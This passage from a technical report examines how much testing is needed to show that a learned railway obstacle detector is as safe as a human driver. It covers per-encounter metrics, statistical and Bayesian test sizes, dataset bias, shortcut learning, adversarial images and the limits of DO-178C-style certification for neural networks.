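The new standard would not remove this difficulty. The draft defines detection as determining the presence or value of a physical property, meaning something measurable about the object, such as its size or reflectivity. An annex lists children's body dimensions for this purpose. A network that finds people in camera images uses patterns learned from examples and has no specified physical property to measure. The 2019 specification and the draft also leave out "proven in use", although the draft adds an option called "practical use".

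Conventional sensors also have the advantage that their limits are usually easy to state. A railway that knows its detector ignores everything below a certain height can cut the grass, lower the threshold or add a second sensor. But knowing the limit does not by itself protect a person lying below that height. At a Japanese crossing with the original software, a learned detector that found nine out of ten people who had fallen over could have saved lives that the laser system could not. Before replacing the laser system, the railway would still have to measure how often the learned detector missed the cars and standing people that the laser system detects reliably.

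## How much testing would prove equality by statistics alone?

Before measuring how often a learned detector misses obstacles, testers have to decide what counts as one test. Developers usually count images, because their datasets consist of images. A railway has to count encounters with obstacles, and a detector that scores well per image can still score badly per encounter.

### Why the score per image misleads

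Suppose the stalled car comes into view 800 m ahead of the commuter train, which is running at 100 km/h and has to react by 490 m. The train covers those 310 m in about 11 seconds, during which a camera taking ten images a second captures 112 images of the car. If a detector finds the car in 90% of such images, its miss rate per encounter could be anything from practically zero to 10%, and real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. If its errors were independent from one image to the next, it would almost never miss the car in all 112. But if it fails only on cars of a certain colour, and one car in ten has that colour, it misses those cars in every image, so its miss rate per encounter is 10%.

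Late detections also distort the score. In a recording of the whole approach, a detector that finds the car in every image taken from 480 m or closer is right in 60% of the images, but it always reports the car too late. Another detector would stop the train in time on every approach, even though it finds the car only between 600 and 500 m and is right in just 12.5% of the images.

Many images are also irrelevant to safety. A benchmark may score detecting a car on a parallel road the same as detecting one on the rails. If a train meets one obstacle in 1,000 hours, a detector that always reports a clear track is right in 99.9992% of images.

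Tagiew objects to two common image scores. Intersection over Union divides the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box by the total area the two boxes cover, but doesn't account for whether an error in position matters for safety. Mean Average Precision builds on this score to summarise how well a detector finds and labels objects, but it rates single images rather than the sequence a train's camera records as the train approaches an obstacle.

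### Measuring in metres and hours

Tagiew's proposed metric for the horn and brake is the distance at which the detector has found X% of the obstacles it approaches, plotted against false alarms per hour. Changing the detector's threshold moves it along a curve, where finding obstacles from farther away means more false alarms.

The choice of X matters because the median distance (X = 50) could be 600 m while the detector still finds one obstacle in ten too late. For the commuter train on dry rail, a target of 1% misses requires a distance of at least 490 m for X = 99. Tagiew prefers distances to a plain miss rate because a detection can be slightly late or very late.

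For false emergency stops, Tagiew takes a limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one in 10,000 hours, from the earlier German project KOMPAS. False horn signals do not block the line, so he suggests a limit of 10⁻² per hour for them, which takes some account of people living nearby. The required detection range depends on the route. If curves block the view beyond 600 m, for example, a longer range brings no benefit.

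Tagiew illustrates the trade-off with curves for two hypothetical detectors. One reaches the required distance with 10⁻⁴ false alarms per hour and the other reaches it only with 10⁻³, so the second causes ten times as many needless stops for the same safety. He drew the curves by intuition and asked other researchers for measurements. Any measured curve would depend on the obstacles, speeds and weather in the test data.

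### Converting between images, encounters and hours

A tolerable hazard rate is a number per hour, while a test produces a number per trial. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion for a program that processes *K* inputs an hour and may fail with probability *P* during *t* hours:

permitted failures per input = −ln(1 − P) / (K × t) ≈ P / (K × t)

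The limit on misses should be calculated per encounter with an obstacle, because a detector can't miss an obstacle on an empty track. On a line with one encounter in 1,000 hours, a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour permits one miss in 10,000 encounters, as calculated earlier. Calculating per image, for a camera that takes 36,000 images an hour, would wrongly set the limit at one failure in 360 billion images.

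By contrast, every image of empty track can produce a false alarm. If the train braked on a detection in a single image, the limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour would permit one false alarm in 360 million images. This is why Tagiew considers avoiding needless stops computationally harder than detecting obstacles in time. If a train encounters an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, a detector with 10⁻² false stops per hour would cause ten needless stops for every real obstacle. An operator would soon want a higher detection threshold, which would lead to more missed obstacles.

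The low limit on false alarms is at least fairly easy to test, because ordinary running supplies the data. A hundred trains running for 300 hours each without a false stop would support the limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour with 95% confidence. The trains would have to cover varied routes, because a signal post that causes no false alarm on one run will probably cause none on the next.

### How many tests without a miss?

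The simplest calculation assumes that the detector never fails during the test. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at *n* = 299. Passing 299 encounters without a miss therefore gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, because a detector with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. The 3/n rule from the previous section approximates this calculation and gives the hourly figures in the table.

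| Claim, with 95% confidence | Test without a single miss | One train running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of encounters missed | 299 encounters | – |
| At most 1 in 10,000 encounters missed | 30,000 encounters | – |
| At most 10⁻⁵ misses per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| At most 10⁻⁷ misses per hour | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| At most 10⁻⁹ misses per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

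All these figures rest on the same assumptions:

- The encounters or hours are a random sample of those the train will meet in service.
- The result of one encounter tells nothing about the result of the next.
- The detector stays unchanged during and after the test.
- Someone can establish reliably, for every encounter, whether the detector reported the obstacle in time.

Testing would take decades even if a fleet shared the hours. Trains in the European region that supplied the accident data described earlier run for a total of roughly 1,050 hours a day, so they would need 78 years to accumulate 30 million hours.

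The test is also hard to pass. A detector that misses 0.5% of obstacles, half the permitted share, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. If the developer decides in advance to allow one miss, the test needs 473 encounters, and if two, 628. Adding encounters only after a miss would weaken the confidence, because it gives a bad detector another chance to pass.

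The 299 encounters can also be used with Tagiew's metric. If the shortest distance at which the detector first reported an obstacle was 510 m, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it finds at least 99% of obstacles by that distance. This holds for any distribution of the distances.

### Staging the encounters

The test takes 30 million hours because the track is empty for nearly all of that time. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, the test includes 30,000 encounters, and only these provide information about misses. If a test team could stage an encounter every 20 minutes, it would need 10,000 hours to stage the same number, a little over a year of testing around the clock.

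Butler and Finelli recognised this exception. They considered a system that must fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, where each test takes a tenth of a second. They calculated that the expected total test time is 1.14 million years if the system receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days if it receives one a month. They thought the exception had little practical value, because real-time systems usually process inputs continuously and checking each answer takes longer than producing it. An obstacle detector also processes images continuously, so the exception doesn't apply to false alarms. It may apply to missed obstacles, because the detector rarely meets an obstacle.

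Staging encounters makes the hourly claim depend on the encounter rate, which must be measured separately. If a railway counts 20 encounters in 20,000 hours, the true rate could be 45% higher than the observed rate (the upper 95% limit), and the permitted share of misses would then fall by about a third. The staged encounters must also resemble real ones, with each type occurring in the same proportion as in real operation. Placing the same dummy at the same crossing 30,000 times amounts to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests.

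### Comparing the detector with a driver

Testers can compare a detector with a fixed target without knowing how good drivers are, but to claim that the detector and drivers are equivalent, they need both rates. Statistics cannot prove that two rates are exactly equal, so testers also have to choose a margin, the largest difference that still counts as equal.

Suppose drivers miss 10% of obstacles, an assumed figure that includes those they notice too late to stop. The tester wants to show that the detector's rate is at most 2 percentage points higher. A detector that is 2 points worse should have no more than a 5% chance of passing, and one that equals the drivers should have an 80% chance. The number of encounters needed for each side is approximately

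n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [h(1 − h) + d(1 − d)] / (m + h − d)²

where *h* and *d* are the true miss rates of human and detector, *m* is the margin, and the two constants come from the 5% and the 80%.

| Drivers miss | Detector really misses | Margin | Encounters for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2 points | 2,800 |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 630 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 point | 11,100 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2 points | 30,600 |
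| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.02 points | 309,000 |

The margin of 2 points allows the detector to miss 20% more often than the drivers. Without any margin, a detector equal to the drivers would pass only 5% of the time, however long the test. A detector that is better than the drivers is much easier to approve, which gives developers a reason to aim above parity even where the law requires no more than that.

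A test of 2,800 encounters is large enough only if each encounter is independent of the others. The 711 decisions in the ATO-Sense data came from only 43 drivers, and results from the same driver tend to be similar. If each driver faces 17 obstacles and the correlation between one driver's results is 0.05 (an invented but modest value), the test needs 1.8 times as many encounters, or about 5,000 from some 300 drivers.

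Testing the driver and the detector on the same encounters can reduce the number needed. If both miss the same 6% of obstacles and each misses another 4% that the other detects, about 1,240 shared encounters are enough. If their errors are unrelated, the test still needs 2,800 encounters, but the same ones can be used for both.

### The classic limits

Butler and Finelli faced this problem at NASA long before learned detectors existed. The usual requirement there was a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a flight of one to ten hours. They considered testing software only by its inputs and outputs. If software had a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in ten hours, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

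Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer who starts with no opinion may believe after *t₀* hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure. One processor for urban trains has a required failure rate below 10⁻¹² per hour. By the rule used in the table above, confirming that rate would take about 340 million years.

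Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing enough. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total test time by the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Frequent faults show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six experimental programs and estimated that exposing the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

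*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies such growth models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests and recommends them as an aid to planning tests. The models are not enough to support a safety claim, because every repair can introduce a new fault. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires test results to come from the same software version as the claim they support, so results collected before a detector is retrained no longer count.

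Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock made the argument famous for road traffic in 2016. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that, under the RAND method, automated cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% better, if some deaths occur during testing, takes about 5 billion miles.

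Standards only partly account for this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, although another part of the standard states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

The classic limits on statistical testing do not rule out every target for a train detector. Butler and Finelli rule out proof by testing for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and they call the range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate. On a line with one encounter in 1,000 hours, safe.trAIn's 1% target works out to 10⁻⁵ per hour, well within the moderate range. A few hundred representative encounters could support it, although collecting them would be a substantial task.

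### Starting from prior evidence

An assessor usually has some opinion of the detector before the test, because the developer has followed a process, tested parts of the system and perhaps built similar detectors. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a starting probability, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. The usual version needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. When the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

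Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, and names a floor below which the rate cannot lie. Many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer. After a test without failures, the worst case is a system that either just meets the goal or is just worse than the claimed limit *p*. The number of failure-free tests needed for a final confidence *c* is then approximately

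n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

In the road example, an assessor who is 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times as safe as human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to claim parity, instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

If the claim is that a train detector misses at most 1% of obstacles, and the assessor is already 90% sure that the true rate is at most 0.1%, then 83 encounters without a miss are enough, instead of 299. For the claim of 10⁻⁷ per hour, 90% confidence in a rate ten times lower cuts the test from 3,400 years to about 950. The method shortens tests that were already feasible, but testing for the strict hourly targets remains impractical.

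Much also depends on where the 90% prior confidence comes from. An assessor who started with 95% would need no test, and the whole proof would rest on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for estimating such confidence: if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% this way takes eight comparable detectors, each known to have met its goal, and the railways have no such record. Zhao and colleagues expect prior confidence to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the vehicle to a stop. A train's brake is also a simple subsystem, but it depends on the detector to report the obstacle.

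One miss during the test greatly increases the number of encounters this method requires. In the train example, if the floor is one miss in 100,000 encounters, the requirement rises from 83 encounters to about 760. The most sceptical assessor consistent with the stated beliefs would take the miss as a sign of a bad detector, because a good one would hardly ever miss.

Retraining can require just as much testing. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must drive 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor no longer has direct grounds for believing that the new version meets the goal.

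Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for clustered failures by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure directly follows another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat misses and false alarms separately. Their unit of analysis is one decision by a safety monitor rather than one camera image, and they concede that even successive decisions are only roughly independent.

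They find that a log which records errors without their type can make an assessor too optimistic. Suppose an assessor believes that a good monitor might almost never commit one particular kind of error. If the log shows an error of that kind, the assessor's conservative confidence drops to zero and later successes can't restore it. If the log shows only "one error", the same assessor regains confidence after a finite number of successes. A railway that wants to use its records this way must therefore log misses and false alarms separately.

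Once a train has braked, nobody can observe directly whether it would have hit something otherwise. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct what would have happened from data recorded before the intervention, and warn that the result depends on the analysts' model.

### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Simulation avoids the wait for real encounters, since a computer can generate thousands overnight. Rare-event methods save more time by concentrating on situations where failures are likely. Importance sampling draws such situations more often than they occur in reality and scales their weight down by the same factor. The related cross-entropy method shifts the sampling step by step towards situations that produce failures.

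Suppose 1% of encounters involve a person lying on the track at dusk, and the detector misses 20% of these people. In 1,000 random encounters, a tester would see about ten such people and two misses. If the tester instead simulates this situation 100 times, they would see about 20 misses and could estimate its miss rate much more precisely. Multiplying that 20% miss rate by the situation's 1% frequency gives its contribution to the overall miss rate, 0.2%.

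The result is accurate only if both factors are. If people actually lie on the track in 3% of encounters, the true contribution is 0.6%. If the simulated person is easier to recognise than a real one and the detector misses only 10% of them, the estimate is half what it should be, and further runs will make it more precise without correcting it. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulation models or similarly detailed inputs. Validating the simulator takes real encounters, so simulation reduces the number needed but cannot replace them. The tester must also have thought to simulate a person lying down.

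### The coupon collector's test

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test that uses the network's internal structure. They reject plain sampling of images because it would require too many samples, citing an estimate that confirming an error probability of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ of them.

The name comes from a puzzle about collecting coupons, in which a collector draws them at random and wants at least one of every type. With 100 equally common types, this takes 519 draws on average. In the test, the coupons are images of obstacles on the track, and the types are classes of images that the network treats alike. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without the network's output changing on the way. The test then proceeds as follows:

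1. Analysts calculate the classes of images that the trained network reports as obstacles.
2. Testers draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has occurred at least once. They repeat this many times to estimate how common each class is.
3. If many images fit no class, the developers retrain the network and start again.
4. Otherwise, the testers suppose that one more class exists, which the network wrongly treats as clear track and which occurs with probability *u*. They calculate how many draws would almost certainly have produced an example.
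5. If those draws produce none, they conclude with the chosen confidence that no such class exists.

The test assumes that analysts can calculate the classes for a real network, which requires replacing some of its operations with smooth approximations. It also assumes that the database contains obstacles in the proportions in which trains meet them, and that the draws are independent. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) argues that looking inside the network is essential for showing that the tests have covered all of it, which plain sampling cannot show.

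It is less clear that the method saves samples. An obstacle image that fits no class is one that the network misses. If a hidden class has a probability of one in 10,000, testers need 10,000 draws on average to find it, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. The plain test needs the same number of draws for that miss rate. For a probability of 10⁻¹², the average is 10¹² draws. The classes show which parts of the network the tests have reached, but they do not make a rare kind of obstacle turn up sooner. The test also counts images, so testers still have to convert its result into misses per encounter.

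Gleirscher and colleagues can accept a fairly high error rate in each detector because they multiply the rates of several detectors to reach the hourly target. In their example, each detector misclassifies 4% of the time. Confirming that a rate is no higher than 4% takes only 74 independent samples without an error. However, the multiplication is valid only if the detectors do not tend to fail on the same obstacles.

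## Why does testing inputs and outputs not settle the matter?

A test of 299 encounters without a miss supports a target miss rate of 1% only if the encounters are a random sample of those in service, someone knows the right answer for each, and the detector doesn't change afterwards. These conditions are hard to meet for a learned detector. Tests of ordinary software have similar limits, but developers can also read the rules in the code and reason about untested cases.

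### The test set and the real track

Footage of people in front of trains is rare, so researchers stage such scenes. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,205 images with 33,556 boxes drawn around people. All the images come from one test centre in Görlitz, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how a detector performs against other backgrounds.

*Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* offers more variety, with 2,500 images from several sources. Its developers picked the images by hand to make the scenes as diverse as possible. That helps to expose weaknesses, but the mix of scenes differs from what a train encounters. For example, if a detector misses 1% of obstacles by day and 10% at night, its measured miss rate is 1.9% in a test where one encounter in ten is at night. On a line where three in ten are at night, it misses 3.7%.

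Testers can correct for darkness by giving the night encounters more weight. They can't do the same for a factor that nobody recorded. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, compare image collections to opinion polls in which interviewers fill quotas with whoever is easiest to reach. They cite one such survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. The error of a test on *n* cases out of a possible *N* is

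mean squared error = ρ² × (N − n)/n × σ²

where σ² measures how much the detector's results vary from case to case, and ρ is the correlation between a case being in the test and the detector handling it correctly. Random selection keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Now take a million encounters, a test of 10,000 and a detector that misses 10%. If ρ is only 0.01, the measured miss rate will typically be wrong by 3 percentage points, as it would be in a random sample of about 100.

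Goldman and Tsotsos go too far when they calculate that testers would need half of all possible images to get within 5 points of the truth. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.1, which their own bound rules out when the test covers less than about 1% of the possible images. But they are right that collecting more images in the same way repeats the same bias, and that the test set alone cannot show how large the bias is. They cite classifiers for two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had gathered the new images by the original procedure.

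Some obstacles are missing from the test. RAIL-BENCH's object test has seven categories: trains, signals, signal poles, catenary poles, road vehicles, bicycles and people. None of these covers a fallen rock. *RailVQA* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret railway scenes, contains a sequence of 20 images in which a bicycle lies across a rail. The object detector logged "No objects" for every image. A second model found the bicycle after receiving an automatic warning to ignore the log. The example is deliberately extreme and doesn't provide a failure rate, but it shows that a detector can overlook an object any driver would recognise.

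Describing the operational design domain carefully does not close this gap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the domain from the region a network has learned, which may cover only part of the domain. For example, a train may encounter a bicycle on the rails at noon in clear weather, with the route, speed, light and weather all within permitted limits, yet the training images may contain nothing like it. Developers can add bicycles to the next test once they think of them, but they have no list of the other objects they have missed.

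### Examples in place of a requirement

Testers of ordinary software compare its output with a written requirement. Nobody can write down what a person looks like in every possible image, so developers supply labelled examples. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. Examples can leave a wide gap because, as Thomas and Conrad note, a task defined by training data may be ambiguous, biased or incomplete. If the test data come from the same process as the training data, they may omit the same cases.

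RAIL-BENCH reports that the annotators of RailSem19, a public collection of 8,500 railway images, usually labelled plants growing on the track as track. A detector trained on these images would learn that a bush between the rails is part of the track, and a test with the same labels would count this mistake as correct.

Missing labels have a similar effect. The RAW-PED collection has 22,302 railway images for detecting people, but RAIL-BENCH left it out of its comparison of datasets because the labels are systematically incomplete in all 135 scenes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people appear in a set of test images and the annotators skip the 100 who are farthest away. A detector that has learned to skip the same people finds all 900 labelled ones and scores 100%, although it misses one person in ten. A better detector finds all 1,000, but the test counts the 100 unlabelled people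 as false alarms.

Scattered labelling mistakes do less to hide a detector's faults, but they limit what a test can measure. If one in 100 boxes labelled as a person actually contains a post, a perfect detector appears to miss 1% of people, which is the maximum miss rate safe.trAIn allows.

Labels also don't show which mistakes are dangerous. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French rail safety authority, describes an imagined train that brakes for a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, but accelerates to the maximum permitted speed when it detects smoke, to get away from the fire. Mistaking a person for a rock is harmless because the train brakes anyway, but mistaking a person for smoke could kill them. A test that counts each mistake as one wrong label misses this difference, so the tester has to know how the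 rest of the train will respond to each label.

### Right for the wrong reason

A network can give correct answers by relying on something that accompanies the object, which researchers call shortcut learning. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a model that recognises ships by the water around them. If every ship in the test is also at sea, the model passes, but it fails when it is shown a ship in dry dock.

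Suppose everyone on the track in a railway detector's training images is a worker in an orange vest. One network learns the shape of a body and another learns the colour orange. Both detect every worker in the test, so their scores are identical, but only the first detects a trespasser in a grey coat. The developers cannot tell from the score or the code which network they have.

Boucault and colleagues explain that training a deep network generally reaches only a local optimum, a set of parameters that small adjustments can't improve, although a better set may exist. Two training runs on the same images can therefore, by chance, end with different parameters and different ways of detecting obstacles.

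In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) used such differences to find errors. They took several networks that do the same job and searched for inputs on which the networks disagree, since at least one must be wrong. Across 15 networks and five datasets, they found thousands of errors, averaging about one per second on a laptop. The networks were state of the art at the time, so networks that do well on ordinary tests can still behave differently on other inputs. The method misses any error that all the networks share, which might well include relying on a shortcut present in all their training data.

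Testing on images from different places than the training images helps. RAIL-BENCH does this with a geographical split, which would expose a network that had memorised one station's background. It would not expose a network that relies on the orange vests if workers wear them at every station. The French authority lists as an open question how developers can show that a network bases its output on the right features.

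### A slightly darker image

In the best-known error from the *DeepXplore* study, a network that steers a car correctly turned left when given an image of a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version of the same image.

Pei and colleagues found this image by calculation. For a fixed network, a computer can work out how a small change in each pixel would change the output. Their program starts with an ordinary image, alters it slightly to make the networks' answers differ more, and repeats this. It can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting. Because the program is designed to find failures, its results show that failures exist close to images the networks handle well, but not how often a car would encounter them.

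Some of these errors would do little harm on a train. In *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, a 2018 University of York article, Simon Burton of Bosch describes a network that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although the frames look the same to a human. He offers this as an illustration, without measurements. The stalled car from earlier appears in more than 100 images before the train has to react, so one wrong answer may not matter. The danger comes from lasting changes, such as dusk, which darkens every image of an approach. Boucault and colleagues mention that a new tint in the windscreen in front of the camera could also degrade a detector's results.

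Testers can repeat a scene under different conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors, such as brightness, fog and the angle of the sun, with ten settings each, produce ten billion versions of a single scene. If the detector followed a written rule, an engineer could calculate where its answer changes and test on both sides of that point. A network has a far more complicated boundary between answers, so passing a test at one brightness doesn't show that it will pass at the next.

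### Retraining

Retraining can change a network's response to any image, so a network can score better overall and still have new faults. Suppose the old version misses the obstacle in 10 of 1,000 test encounters and the new version misses it in 6. The new version may have corrected 8 of the old errors and introduced 4 new ones, on obstacles that the old version detected. Retraining networks on the errors that *DeepXplore* found improved their accuracy by up to 3%, but an average does not show whether the networks got worse on particular images.

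The test set also becomes less useful when developers learn from it. Braband and Schäbe require that data used for validation play no part in training. If developers add the 10 missed encounters to the training images, those encounters are no longer an independent check. Even if developers use the test only to pick the best of 20 retrained versions, part of that version's lead over the others will be luck.

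Freezing the network avoids all this, and Braband and Schäbe assume a frozen network. But they also require that its surroundings not change, which no railway can promise for the 30 or 40 years that a train may run. Boucault and colleagues point to ageing sensors, replacement sensors with different sensitivity and new housings for signal lights. A railway therefore has to choose between keeping a detector whose test evidence slowly goes out of date and adopting a new version whose evidence it must rebuild. It also has to keep each old version and record the input data so that accident investigators can reproduce what the detector did.

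### What certification adds for ordinary software

Aircraft software faces the same shortage of tests, and regulators have long asked for more than test results. The main aviation standard, DO-178C, sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined what happens when a developer applies it to a neural network. At the higher levels, the developer of an ordinary program does roughly the following:

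1. Write down what the program must do, and break this down into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from.
2. Link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement.
3. Have people review the requirements and the code for errors and contradictions.
4. Test every requirement, and measure which parts of the code the tests have exercised.

These steps let a small number of tests cover a large number of cases. For example, a crossing detector might have the written rule "ignore anything lower than 30 cm". A reviewer can see that the rule uses only height. Tests with objects of 29 and 31 cm then show how the rule treats a box, a dog or a suitcase of any height, provided the sensor measures the height correctly. If some part of the code never runs during the tests, either a test is missing or the code contains a function that nobody asked for.

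Dmitriev and colleagues identify three points where this fails for a network, and Thomas and Conrad apply them to trains. The first is traceability. An engineer can link the requirement about height to a line of code, but cannot say which of a network's parameters implement "recognise a person who is crouching". DO-178C lets developers keep some values, such as those in a configuration table, in a separate data file, but they must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network.

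Reviewers can't check requirements for accuracy or consistency if the requirements exist only as millions of numbers. They can run the network on test data instead, and Thomas and Conrad accept that this meets some of the verification objectives. But doing so replaces an independent check, the review, with more input-output testing.

The remaining issue is coverage. A conventional program with 20 separate yes-or-no decisions has about a million possible paths, and each test follows only one. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops. For each artificial neuron, it multiplies the inputs by stored parameters, adds the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative sum with zero. Processing a single image runs these few lines millions of times. Some sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so one image exercises every line and both outcomes of the decision.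 That also satisfies the strictest measure in DO-178C, which requires tests to exercise each condition within a decision separately, because this decision has only one condition.

Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead, counting a neuron as covered once some test input has pushed its output above a threshold.

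That measure is more informative but still weak. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that classifies images as faces or cars and mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. An ordinary face activates the neuron for noses and a red car activates the neuron for red, so these two images cover both neurons without revealing the error. Testing every combination is infeasible, because even 100 neurons that can each be on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations. Goldman and Tsotsos cite experiments in which neuron coverage had no significant correlation with performance or with resistance to manipulated images. They add that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases.

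Researchers still disagree about a replacement. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) examines a newer criterion called NLC, which its inventors presented as the only one to meet all eight of their design requirements, and concludes that it does not qualify as a coverage criterion. NLC's value has no upper limit, so a tester could never say that coverage was complete.

Despite these problems, Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every objective at Level D, the second lowest. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, for which Level D requires no evidence. This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it works because the standard doesn't require the missing evidence when a failure would do little harm. A train's failure to report a person on the track could do serious harm. A follow-up, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023),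 aims at Level C by linking the items in its dataset to written data requirements, which reviewers then check by sampling. The links show which requirements the images represent, but not what the network learned from them.

### Drivers pass a test too

An obvious objection is that railways already trust human drivers, though nobody can inspect how their perception works. An examiner rides in the cab, watches what the driver does and signs a form, without tracing the rules to anything in the driver's brain. If testing inputs and outputs is enough for a driver, it seems unfair to demand more from a neural network.

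One reply is that the examiner already knows what most people can see. A candidate who stops for a car in sunshine will also recognise a car in the shade, a bicycle on the rails or a person in a grey coat, because practically everyone with normal eyesight does. The exam only has to check what candidates may lack, such as knowledge of the route and the rules. It is unsafe to assume that a network will recognise obstacles as broadly. Müller recommends that safety audits take account of mismatches between what an AI system can do and what people expect of it.

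Railways also know how drivers usually fail. Drivers get tired, drink, lose their eyesight or look at a phone, and railways respond with limits on working hours, medical checks and rules. Railways have licensed drivers for generations, so they know roughly how people who pass the exam go on to perform, but they have no such record for networks that pass a test.

The last difference is that drivers are separate individuals, while every train would run the same network. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who passes the driver's exam has a 1% chance of having a serious blind spot, such as failing to notice fallen trees in snow. Among 500 drivers, about five will have it. If a network that passes its test has the same 1% chance and runs on all 500 trains, most likely no train is affected, but there is a 1% chance that every train is. The average number of affected trains is five in both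 cases, but if the network has the blind spot, one bad winter could bring a series of accidents before anyone understood the cause.

This reply is good but incomplete. Shared human competence is a better reason to expect drivers to recognise an obstacle than to expect them to notice it in time, and the simulator and field results described earlier show that they often notice small or dark objects late. The railways' knowledge of drivers is also patchy, since nobody has measured how often a driver misses an obstacle completely. Some weaknesses of networks, such as poor performance in the dark, are also becoming familiar.

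Uniformity also has advantages. Testers can put one network through 30,000 encounters without tiring it, and the result applies to every copy with matching cameras and installation. Once they know about a blind spot, they can withdraw or restrict the whole fleet in a day. The comparison with drivers therefore justifies a much longer and more varied test for a network than for a driver, but it doesn't show that no test could be enough.

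### If the sample really were random

Testing a random sample from true operating conditions is a valid way to measure a failure rate, and it requires no understanding of the network. Goldman and Tsotsos accept this and give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If X-rays there change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample of the hospital's future images, though not of another hospital's.

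A railway could do something similar by fitting cameras to its trains and running the detector in the background while drivers stay in charge. Braband and Schäbe consider such a test feasible, especially where data collection is easy to automate. The average error rate would then already include errors caused by shortcuts and fragility. If a detector relies on orange vests, for example, the results will include its failures to detect people without them, in proportion to how often such people are on the track.

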